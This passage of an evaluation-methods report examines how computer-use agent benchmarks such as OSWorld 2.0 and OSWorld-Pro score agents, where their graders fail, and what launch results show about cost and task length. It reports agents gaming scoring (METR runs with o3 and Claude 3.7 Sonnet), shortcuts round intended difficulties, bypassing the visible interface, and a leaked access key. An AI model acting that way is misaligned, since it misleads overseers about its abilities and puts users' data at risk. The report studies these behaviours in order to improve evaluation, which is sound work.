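A program can score most checkpoints without judgement. For example, it opens the spreadsheet the agent saved, or reads the calendar's stored events, and compares the values with the expected ones. *OSWorld 2.0* uses these functional checks wherever it can.

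Some requirements are harder to check with code, such as whether an edited photograph meets a visual description or an email suits its recipient. For these, the team uses a language model as a judge, which answers a list of yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall mark. Model judges account for 11.53% of the benchmark's total score and no more than half of the score on any task.

To test the judges, the team took three states from each of 20 tasks, had people mark every model-judged checkpoint, and compared the answers. It calculated agreement in two ways:

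agreement = correct decisions / all decisions

weighted agreement = (Σ weights of correctly judged checkpoints) / (Σ all weights)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human markers on 98.5% of checkpoints, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort on 94.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 at medium effort on 93.0%. Opus 4.6 and the highest-effort GPT-5.4 disagreed partly because they were stricter than the human markers. The team chose Sonnet 4.6 as the marker, which had a weighted agreement of 98.6%.

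The model judge determines 11.53% of the score and has an error rate of 1.4%, so its errors should change partial scores by only about 0.16 percentage points. Binary completion is more sensitive to these errors, because one wrong "no" marks a correct result as incomplete. On a task with three model-judged checkpoints, if the judge wrongly rejected each with an independent probability of 1.5%, it would mark about 4% of correct solutions as incomplete. That is tolerable, but the validation covered only 60 states, and the judges were less reliable on images than on text. A stronger agent may also produce results unlike any the team labelled.

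Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that WebArena used a model judge without measuring its accuracy or consistency. The judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by the paper's co-author ddkang, reports that the judge also made mistakes on problems as simple as whether 45 + 8 equals 63. Together with text matching that ignored irrelevant material in an answer, these faults raised WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

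### Grading the steps along the way

OSWorld-Pro, which a team at NVIDIA released in September 2026, grades intermediate subgoals instead of the final state. It has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. The agent must complete each subgoal before starting any that depend on it.

A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. For each step in the recorded trajectories, annotators then marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 person-hours. A single task could take an annotator 20 hours.

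Repeating that work for every new model would be impractical, so a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, does the routine grading. It reads each trajectory, which may include hundreds of screenshots, in a single request. Grading the full set costs about $250. According to Dong, the judge agrees with the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether an agent completed a subgoal, while independent human reviewers agree with them 95.6% of the time.

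The judge is much worse at recognising infeasible subgoals. It scored 61.9 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 91.6 for people. It marked only 5.1% of cases as infeasible, while people marked 15.3%. More reasoning made the judge worse at this task. The effect on the main score is limited because that score uses human labels for which subgoals were feasible.

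OSWorld-Pro's main score is the share of tasks on which an agent completes every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, 77.7%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7%. The difference is about six tasks, which is too few to show much about which model is better. Opus 5 scored higher on OSWorld, but we can't tell how much of that gap comes from OSWorld-Pro's stricter grading, because its tasks are also different and involve more applications.

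Scoring by subgoal ranks the models differently from scoring by whole task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%, but Opus 5 finished slightly more tasks (75.7% against 74.8%) because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. If subgoals failed independently, an agent with an 85.6% pass rate would complete only about 24% of tasks with about nine subgoals each. Failures are expected to cluster, because an agent that gets stuck on the second subgoal can't complete the seven after it.

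The step labels also show problems that a final score would miss. Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task after spending 59 steps on actions unrelated to any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 made progress on only 41.0% of steps that involved dragging or moving the pointer, while Opus 4.8 did so on 74.3%.

Unlike checks on the final state, subgoals assume a particular route through the task. An agent that took an unexpected but legitimate route through an OSWorld-Pro task could skip a listed subgoal and lose credit. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also one of the tested models, which may bias the scores, although its grading placed it below four other models.

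### Credit the agent didn't earn

Zhu and colleagues argue that a trustworthy score must meet two conditions. *Outcome validity* means that the evaluator gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. They assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and found problems with outcome validity in seven and task validity in seven.

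A check that is too loose reduces outcome validity. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks to zoom out a little. The evaluator checks only that the zoom has decreased, so an agent that shrank the page to an unreadable 10% would pass.

Tasks where the right response is to do nothing can also inflate scores. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the records unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. OSWorld has a smaller version of this problem because some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. An agent that declared every task infeasible would presumably score about 8%.

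An agent can also produce the required result without facing the intended difficulty. One OSWorld 2.0 task requires a passing score in Chrome's built-in Dino game, a running and jumping game that is difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots. GPT-5.5 inserted a script into the page that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys automatically. The evaluator was right to pass it because it got the score, but the result doesn't show whether the agent can react to a changing screen.

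The OSWorld 2.0 team dealt with such cases by reading trajectories and giving each one of three labels for every kind of difficulty the task contained:

- *Handled* if the agent met the difficulty and overcame it.
- *Blocked* if the difficulty made it fail.
- *Untested* if the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for some other reason, or took a shortcut around it.

GPT-5.5's run on the Dino game is "untested" both for acting on a moving screen and for following changes during the task.

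These categories contain so few tasks that shortcuts can change completion rates considerably. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks that involve a moving screen, the best result in that comparison. One of the three was the Dino game. Another was apparently the hotel booking, where it used the website's internal addresses and also received full marks. The 50% completion rate is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 can handle moving screens. The Dino game is also one of the ten tasks with changing requirements, of which GPT-5.5 again completed three.

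Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a chart may not care whether the agent clicked through menus or wrote a script. Calling a site's internal functions with the user's login is riskier, because the agent may skip warnings or confirmations shown in the visible interface. OSWorld 2.0 reports that GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 45. These figures include forcing programs to close and changing system settings, so many of the cases probably did not raise the agent's score.

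An agent can also get full marks for a run that causes damage. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a machine learning project and uploaded it to GitLab, a site for sharing code. It scored 1.0, but one uploaded file contained a secret access key the agent had seen earlier. A separate safety check caught the leak, but this did not affect the score. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of models that grade computer-use agents, is stricter. Its human annotators fail a run if it causes unrequested changes that someone would have to repair. That seems closer to how a user would judge the work.

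Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool that automatically searches for scoring flaws that allow a high score without doing the tasks. They tried it on ten agent benchmarks, again including WebArena and OSWorld. It found 219 flaws and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any task.

This shows that the benchmarks were open to abuse, but not that agents on the leaderboards abused them. The tool was searching for flaws, whereas an ordinary agent is trying to do a task. However, Wang and colleagues cite tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of runs without being told to. How often this happens on a particular benchmark remains unclear. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that most studies examine deliberately planted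 opportunities to game the scoring or flaws specific to one benchmark, and that the field lacks a common way to audit existing tests.

### Correct work marked wrong

Evaluators can also reject correct work. Epoch AI found an OSWorld task that asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the evaluator also requires the start and end times to be noon. In another task, the stored answer to a calculation was 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27, so an agent that did the arithmetic correctly would fail.

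Ambiguous instructions cause less obvious scoring errors. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the intended meaning was clear. An agent that picked the unintended meaning would get no credit, even if it operated the software perfectly. Still, Epoch AI considers OSWorld's rate of invalid tasks normal for an AI benchmark.

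Changes to live websites also cause false failures. Zhu and colleagues checked OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks in 2025 and found that such changes had broken 13. They report that this lowered one leading agent's score on these tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, they seem to have assumed that the agent would otherwise have passed all 13, so the true loss was probably smaller. Over all 369 OSWorld tasks, the broken tasks could have lowered the agent's score by at most about 3.5 points.

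Long tasks are more vulnerable to scoring errors because they have more checks. OSWorld 2.0 has about 2,900 checkpoints, or about 27 per task. If just 0.5% of them wrongly rejected correct work, and these faults were scattered at random, about 13% of tasks would be impossible to pass in full (1 − 0.995^27). Partial scores would hardly change.

At least one such fault affected a launch run. In an application for a student visa document, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It asked the simulated user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application, but lost credit because the evaluator treated two ways of writing the same information as different.

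It is harder to say how common this is. The OSWorld 2.0 team labelled the launch trajectories of four models, using "scoring/environment mismatch" for failures that "plausibly" involve a difference between what the agent appeared to achieve and what the environment or scoring program recorded. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of trajectories received this label.

The label covers expired sessions, missing files and unexpected resets as well as scoring mistakes, so it doesn't show that the evaluator marked a third or more of the runs incorrectly. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels from written reports of each run and people then verified them, but this is not the same as marking the finished work again. A run could also have several labels, for example if the agent lost its session and also made an unrelated mistake.

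The published totals allow a rough check on that last point. Another label marks runs whose final result was plausible or partly complete but did not meet the task's exact requirements. Each model has only 108 runs, so many must have both labels. The last column of the table below gives the smallest possible number that do.

| Model | Tasks completed | Plausible mismatch | Inexact final result | Runs with both, at least |
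|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 5 | 33 | 103 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 46 | 97 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 46 | 92 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 43 | 91 | 26 |

Altogether, at least 119 of the 168 trajectories with a plausible mismatch also had an inexact result. For GPT-5.5, at most 16 runs had a mismatch without an inexact result. Faulty scoring is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. These counts don't set a firm upper limit on how many it explains, because the labelling model had access to the scoring feedback. If the evaluator wrongly rejected a form field, the labelling model might have recorded an inexact result for that reason alone.

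The label suggests that environment and scoring problems were common enough to investigate, and that the completion rates reported at launch may be somewhat too low. Qian's audit of failure verdicts on other benchmarks suggests the same, though its error rate may not apply to OSWorld 2.0.

A better estimate would require people to mark a random sample of failed runs without seeing the official score. This kind of marking took about 800 hours for *OSReward* (2026), which tests automatic graders for computer-use agents. Three annotators independently judged each trajectory and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. OSWorld 2.0's runs are especially long and would be slow to mark, but a sample of 50 would show whether false failures affect a few percent of tasks or a quarter of them.

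### Repairs

These errors are hard to find before a benchmark is released. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in April 2024, but still had to repair it extensively in July 2025. Xie and colleagues then asked people to compare new results only with other results from the repaired version.

The repairs also made older and newer scores harder to compare. Epoch AI found that the team had since changed about another 10% of the task instructions. When a developer removes an error that made a task impossible, scores rise even if agents haven't improved. Epoch AI praised the effort but considered continual changes unusual for a benchmark used to measure progress over time.

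OSWorld 2.0 addresses both problems with self-hosted websites and fixed releases. But a fault in a fixed release stays there even after it is known, so comparing scores requires checking which release each one used.

Automatic auditing may make repairs faster. Wang and colleagues extended their tool to propose a fix, attack the repaired benchmark and repeat. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. For WebArena and OSWorld, the tool found no remaining exploits after three rounds. The repairs close the loopholes this tool could find, but they wouldn't necessarily make a strict evaluator accept a correct visa application or make an agent play the Dino game from screenshots.

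Some benchmark designers have started to publish how their tests compare with the 43-item checklist that Zhu and colleagues drew up from their audit. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific results, reports its compliance in each area. A separate agent calculates every score, so the agent under test can't supply its own scoring code, and another agent looks for attempts to game the evaluation. The paper also reports that the benchmark has no baseline from human researchers.

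## What the scores show about task length and cost

The launch results for OSWorld 2.0 all use the same release, so they are easier to compare with one another than with most later scores. They cover seven models, each allowed up to 500 steps per task.

### The launch results

The table gives the scores that *OSWorld 2.0* reports, with the Claude and GPT models at their highest reasoning settings. "Completed" means binary completion.

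| Model | Actions per step | Completed | Partial score | Cost per task | Steps per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.4 | 103 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.6 | 161 | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.5 | 95 | 37,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.1 | 191 | 260,000 |
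| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.8 | 318 | 151,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.3 | 253 | 186,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.4 | 327 | 71,000 |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.6 | 179 | 63,000 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.8 | 174 | 29,000 |

The top scores differ by a few tasks. Opus 4.8 completed about 22 tasks with batching, and GPT-5.5 completed 14. Each task is worth about 0.9 points, so a model could gain or lose two or three points by luck.

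An attempt with Opus 4.8 cost as much as 1.6 hours of a person's time at $45 an hour, and about four attempts in five left something wrong. Dividing the cost per attempt by the completion rate gives $351 per completed task for Opus 4.8 with batching, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7 with batching. MiniMax M3 was cheapest at $52, but it finished only five tasks. These figures exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, which could be considerable if someone has to go through an expense claim line by line.

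The last few percentage points of task completion were the most expensive. With batching, Opus 4.8 cost about $39 more per task than Opus 4.7 and completed 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks, or roughly $1,600 for each extra completed task.

*OSWorld 2.0* measures efficiency mainly in output tokens, and GPT-5.5 used a sixth as many as Opus 4.8. It cost about a third as much. The gap in cost was smaller presumably because developers also charge for what the model reads, and an agent reads new screenshots throughout a task.

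Models that took more steps did not finish more tasks. MiniMax M3 averaged 327 steps, more than three times as many as Opus 4.8 with batching.

### What extra computation bought

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation raises partial credit rather than completion, but its comparison between models doesn't support this very well. Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, and its completion rate was 7.6 points higher, while its partial score was only 5.3 points higher. The two models also differ in many ways besides the amount of computation they used.

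Giving the same model more steps provides better evidence. The table combines completion rates and costs from Snorkel AI's page on *OSWorld 2.0* with partial scores from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Opus 4.7 took one action per step in these runs, and the costs are for all 108 tasks.

| Step budget | Opus 4.7 completed | Opus 4.7 partial | Opus 4.7 cost | GPT-5.5 completed | GPT-5.5 partial | GPT-5.5 cost |
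|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.6% | 20.3% | $1,030 | 13.0% | 46.7% | $1,880 |
| 300 | 13.0% | 39.8% | $2,470 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $2,750 |
| 500 | 13.9% | 49.1% | $3,870 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $2,750 |

Raising the step limit from 150 to 300 increased the number of tasks Opus 4.7 completed from five to 14. Raising it again to 500 cost about another $1,400, added 9.3 points of partial credit and led to one more completed task. GPT-5.5's results hardly changed because it rarely came near the limit. The team labeled a shortage of steps or time as a serious limitation for GPT-5.5 on one task and for Opus 4.7 on 26.

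Longer reasoning had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raising its effort from medium to maximum increased the cost per task from $14.4 to $22.3 and the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%. Its completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

The scoring method helps explain this. In a September 2026 talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, its lead author Mengqi Yuan pointed out that an agent can get the beginning of a task wrong and still earn credit for the end. With more steps, an agent can fill in more fields and attach more files, each of which may earn credit, but to complete the task it must also correct any earlier mistakes.

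The team sorted the launch agents' activity into categories and found that every model spent less than 7% of it on recovering from errors and repairing them. The models in this analysis left more than 85% of their tasks unfinished, so the low share is unlikely to mean that they made few mistakes.

Raising an agent's checkpoint pass rate also increases task completion mainly when the agent already passes nearly every checkpoint. In the earlier example of 27 independent checkpoints, going from a 95% to a 97% pass rate raises the chance of completing the task from 25% to 44%, while going from 50% to 60% leaves it near zero. Real failures cluster, so the effect is less extreme, but the same extra computation should still help a stronger model finish more additional tasks than a weaker one.

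Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, seems to score higher with more effort. Snorkel AI lists it twice at each of five effort levels, without explaining how the two sets of runs differ. In one set, the partial score rose from 54.9% at low effort to 68.3% at maximum effort, and completion rose from 22.3% to 31.4%. In the other, the partial score rose from 59.1% to 77.7% and completion from 18.8% to 44.3%.

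The second set looks less reliable because it includes the 44.3% result, which seems to leave out some tasks, and because completion dropped between the third and fourth effort levels. Still, both sets contradict the general claim that more computation doesn't help agents finish tasks.

### Completion by task length

*OSWorld 2.0* divides its 108 tasks into five groups by how long annotators thought a skilled person would need, and gives completion rates for four models, not including Opus 4.8. The table below converts those rates into numbers of tasks.

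| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 6 (24%) | 5 (20%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 4 (19%) | 4 (19%) | 3 (14%) | 2 (10%) |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 4 (17%) | 4 (17%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) | 0 |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

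The totals for three of the models differ by one task from the main results. Each group has so few tasks that one task can noticeably change the percentage, so any single cell is weak evidence. GPT-5.5's fall from 24% to 17% over the first three groups is a difference of two tasks, from six to four. Even zero out of 17 is statistically compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 16% on tasks of that length.

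Combining the last two groups gives stronger evidence of a difference between shorter and longer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes and one of the 38 longer ones. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of shorter tasks would occur only about 1% of the time.

The launch agents did worse on long tasks, although length may not be the direct cause. Longer tasks may also need more specialised software or have more checkpoints to satisfy. Separating these effects would take experiments that vary only task length.

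### Compounding errors

A common explanation for the decline is that small errors add up, as in the earlier estimate for tasks of 300 steps. If every mistake is fatal and each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is

P(complete) = *p*ⁿ

At 300 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 5% of tasks (0.99^300). One that gets 99.9% right finishes about 74%. Finishing half requires about 99.77%. On this model, a drop in the error rate that is barely noticeable on a ten-step task could turn an agent that nearly always fails at 300 steps into one that usually succeeds.

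But many mistakes on a computer aren't fatal. An agent can close the wrong menu, retype an amount or reopen a file. If it makes an error with probability *e* at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors before the end, the formula becomes

P(complete) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

An agent with a 1% error rate per step would finish 5% of 300-step tasks if it repaired none of its mistakes, 22% if it repaired half, and 74% if it repaired 90%. Repairing 90% of mistakes therefore has the same effect as cutting the error rate to 0.1%. But an agent can only repair mistakes it notices, and some actions, such as submitting a claim, may be impossible to undo.

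The formula also treats a "step" as a fixed unit of work, but the amount of work in a step depends on the harness. Applied to the launch results, it gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 98.5% per step with batching and 99.1% without it. The second rate is higher because acting one click at a time divides the same work into more steps, not because the model is more careful.

The completion rates by length don't fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human work either. If tasks in the shortest group typically took a person half an hour, a constant risk that gave GPT-5.5 its 24% completion rate there would have given it about 4% in the second group and under 1% in the third. It actually completed 19% and 17%. More likely, the agent could complete some tasks and not others for reasons that had little to do with length.

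Claude Fable 5's scores provide another rough check. Yutori lists it at 86.0% on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified. Simple compounding from that score predicts about 22% on tasks ten times as long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Fable 5 scored 36.1% on OSWorld 2.0. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of work, but the estimate seems to have been too low.

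### Human time and agent difficulty

METR's best-known measure of AI progress also relates success to how long tasks take people. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of the form

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is the same function as in the Rasch model above. When *t* equals *h*, the result is 50%. Unlike the compounding formula, the curve makes no assumption about steps or about how errors arise.

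In the METR study that *OSWorld 2.0* cites, human completion time mainly determined whether agents succeeded on software engineering tasks. The launch results on OSWorld 2.0 are too low to calculate a meaningful horizon, since none of the four models reached 50% even on tasks under 45 minutes. But they can still show whether tasks that are quick for people are also easy for agents.

The team called a task easy for people if it would take them less than 30 minutes, and hard if it would take more than two hours. A task counted as easy for agents if five models' partial scores averaged above 0.7, and hard if they averaged below 0.3.

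| For people | Easy for agents | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | — | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | — | 76.3% |

Tasks that take people longer tended to be harder for agents, with the share of hard tasks rising from 44.4% to 76.3%. *OSWorld 2.0* emphasizes the 11.1% and concludes that METR's findings on software only partly apply to general computer use.

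The 11.1% is weak evidence. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the published percentages fit only one split, with nine easy tasks, 61 medium and 38 hard. Only one of the nine was easy for agents, so reclassifying one more as easy for agents would double the figure.

The standard for "easy for agents" was also very hard to meet. The five models appear to include MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which each earned about 22% of the available credit overall. If both scored 22% on a task, the average would be only 0.69 even if the other three got full marks. The 11.1% figure therefore partly reflects how weak two of the models were.

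The broader conclusion may still be right. A person can close a moving pop-up in a second, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 4.7% of the credit on the six tasks with moving screens, compared with 41.5% overall. The time a person needs is also a poor guide to difficulty when a task requires watching an edited video to check the result, which is quick for a person but awkward for a model that sees only still frames.

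Agents needed more steps on tasks that take people longer. They averaged more than 150 steps on every task that takes a person over two hours. Human time seems to predict how many steps an agent will take better than it predicts whether the agent will succeed.

### Scores since June

Scores rose quickly after the launch. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave an OSWorld 2.0 score of 70.57%, averaged over five runs. This must be a partial score rather than a completion rate, although Anthropic called it a "first-attempt success rate". According to Steel.dev, the same card listed Opus 4.8 at 55.7%, which is close to that model's partial score at launch (54.8%) and far from its completion rate (20.6%).

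On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had earned a partial score of 77.9% and fully completed 41.7% of tasks, again averaged over five runs. Anthropic used the benchmark's August release with the benchmark team's later fixes, and added fixes to task setup and grading that it had reported to the team. It used Claude Opus 4.8 as the model judge instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the launch runs had used. Safety filters stopped Fable 5.1 on some tasks, which scored zero, so its ability may be somewhat higher than its score.

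Anthropic retested two older models under these conditions. Opus 5's score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and Fable 5's rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. The models hadn't changed, so the gains presumably came mostly from the new task files and grading. Both gains were larger than Fable 5.1's 2.5-point lead over Opus 5.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model earned a partial score of 72.6% on the August release's offline subset, which leaves out tasks that need the internet. The page gives no completion rate. In simulations of running time, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 96 minutes, so Astra is probably faster than a skilled worker on a typical task, though it doesn't always finish.

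Costs may be falling too. Steel.dev lists Simular's agent Sai at $15.70 per task, with a partial score of 73.0% and 28.25% of tasks completed. That is about $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of Opus 4.8's cost at launch. Simular, which helped develop the benchmark, measured these figures itself.

Cheaper models also overtook the June leader. By 3 September, Yutori listed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 59.0% and Kimi K3 at 58.3%, compared with 22.1% for Kimi 2.6. Yutori's own agent, Navigator n2, had a partial score of 62.0% with 300 steps and 65.2% with 500.

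### Which scores can be compared

The safest comparisons are between results from the same release, set of tasks and harness. *OSWorld 2.0* tells researchers to compare results only within one official release. Results from the same release may still not be comparable, because the August release has a full version and an offline subset, and Anthropic modified it further.

The table groups newer results by who ran them and how. The figures and conditions come from Steel.dev unless a primary source is named above.

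| Run by | Tasks | Model or agent | Completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Release not given | Claude Opus 5 | — | 70.6% |
| Anthropic, July | Release not given | Claude Opus 4.8 | — | 55.7% |
| Anthropic, September | August release, modified | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Anthropic, September | August release, modified | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Anthropic, September | August release, modified | Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% |
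| OpenAI | August release, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | — | 72.6% |
| Benchmark's team | August release, offline subset | Claude Opus 5 | — | 70.2% |
| OpenAI | August release, offline subset | GPT-5.6 Sol | — | 65.7% |
| Google | August release, offline subset | Gemini 4 Argon | — | 69.2% |
| Snorkel AI | Release not given | Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Snorkel AI | Release not given | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
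| Meta | August release | Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% |

Claude Opus 5's partial scores at maximum effort range from 68.3% to 75.4% in this table. Snorkel AI's other set of runs extends the range to 77.7%, with completion rates from 31.4% to 44.3%. Test conditions alone could easily produce a five-point gap between two models on different rows.

Opus 5 appears in several groups, so other models can be compared through it. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Opus 5 in Anthropic's September tests, and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 points above it on the offline subset. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra therefore look about equal, although their headline scores differ by more than five points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.5 points below Opus 5 on the offline subset and 5.6 points below it in Snorkel AI's runs, so this method gives fairly consistent results for at least one model.

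The comparison is still approximate. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, and Google used its own harness and reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon. Both practices tend to raise a score. Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.25% of tasks according to Snorkel AI's page, but 32.0% according to Meta's own report.

These differences are too small to account for all the progress since June. In Anthropic's July figures, Opus 5 scores about 15 points higher than Opus 4.8 in partial credit. Snorkel AI has two maximum-effort results for Opus 5, and even the lower completion rate is about 1.5 times the best at launch.

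Most companies lead with partial scores, which are higher, while Epoch AI charts completion rates. Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7% on the same runs, so in more than half of them the agent left something undone or did something wrong.

### Newer models and the longest tasks

Steel.dev's board has no entries for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Results on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of long professional tasks, suggest that completion rates have kept rising. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%, compared with 24.0% for the best system when the benchmark launched. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra, which is too far from Snorkel AI's figure for noise to explain, so it is probably a partial score.

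It is less clear whether newer models can finish the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks, because Anthropic and OpenAI report only averages over all the tasks they used. Fable 5.1's score of 41.7% corresponds to about 45 tasks. A person can finish 70 of the 108 tasks in less than 137 minutes, so Fable 5.1 could have failed all 38 longer tasks and still reached that score by completing 64% of the shorter ones, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5 in June.

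Snorkel AI's page repeats the June finding that leading agents complete almost none of the longest tasks, but it cites no results from newer models. According to a Stanford lab's page on *OSWorld 2.0*, task-by-task results for eight AI systems are public. Matching those results to the estimated human times would show whether completion still drops to zero beyond 163 minutes for those systems.

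## Losing constraints that were stated earlier

Agents left most of the long tasks unfinished in June 2026, and *OSWorld 2.0* names lost constraints as one of the main reasons. Its examples include file formats and naming rules that were in the instructions but that the agent didn't follow. A score can't confirm that explanation, because an agent that forgot a naming rule loses the same checkpoint as one that misread it. To tell these apart, researchers have to look at what the agent had read and what it did afterwards.

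### Kinds of constraint

Constraints differ in what they govern, which affects whether a benchmark can detect a breach.

| Kind | Example | Where a breach shows |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Save the 3D model under a given name, or keep a video's frame rate | In the finished file |
| Content | Charge conference airfare to account 10120, or stay under a budget cap | In the values the agent entered |
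| Conduct | Ask before deleting an email | In the record of actions, and often nowhere else |
| Standing policy | Keep every new code repository private | In the result or the record of actions, depending on the rule |

OSWorld 2.0 scores the final state of the computer, so it mainly tests constraints on what the agent produces. Testing a constraint on how the agent works, such as asking before deleting a message, requires checking the agent's actions, because the inbox looks the same whether or not the agent asked.

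Standing policies apply to every task, even if the user doesn't mention them, and they can conflict with what the user wants. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) ranks an organisation's policies above the user's preferences, and those preferences above the instruction for the current task. If a company keeps all its repositories private and a user asks for a public one, the agent should keep it private.

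### Ways to break a constraint

An agent may forget a constraint, misread it, apply it to only some of the items it covers, or ignore it to finish the task. A reminder should help an agent that forgot the constraint, but it may do little for one that misread or ignored it.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a shopping agent that filtered for new products but, many pages later, put a "Renewed" one in the basket. The restriction was still in the model's context window (the text and images it can take into account at once). They class this as forgetting and have a separate category for cases where the harness has cut or summarised the relevant text. Another agent, told to change file permissions "except those of mine", misread the exception rather than forgetting it, and changed the permissions on everything.

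Runs from OSWorld 2.0 illustrate the other two problems. MiniMax M3 identified the applicants whose CVs it had to collect but delivered only one of the files. GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on a slide animation called Morph and identified the techniques in it, but then produced a series of rendered pictures instead of the editable objects the task required. Since it had identified the techniques, this looks more like substituting a convenient alternative than forgetting.

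A model can also remember a constraint and still break it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) had models develop ideas over several turns and found that they could nearly always recall the constraint when checked after each turn. But under a prompt that put pressure on the model, Gemini Flash-Lite failed the standard for following the constraint in 42.1% of runs at the first turn, 78.9% at the second and 86.8% at the fifth. GPT-5.4's failure rate never exceeded 21.1%. A test that only asked models to repeat their instructions would have missed these failures. Each combination of model and prompt had only 38 runs, but Flash-Lite's decline is too large to be noise.

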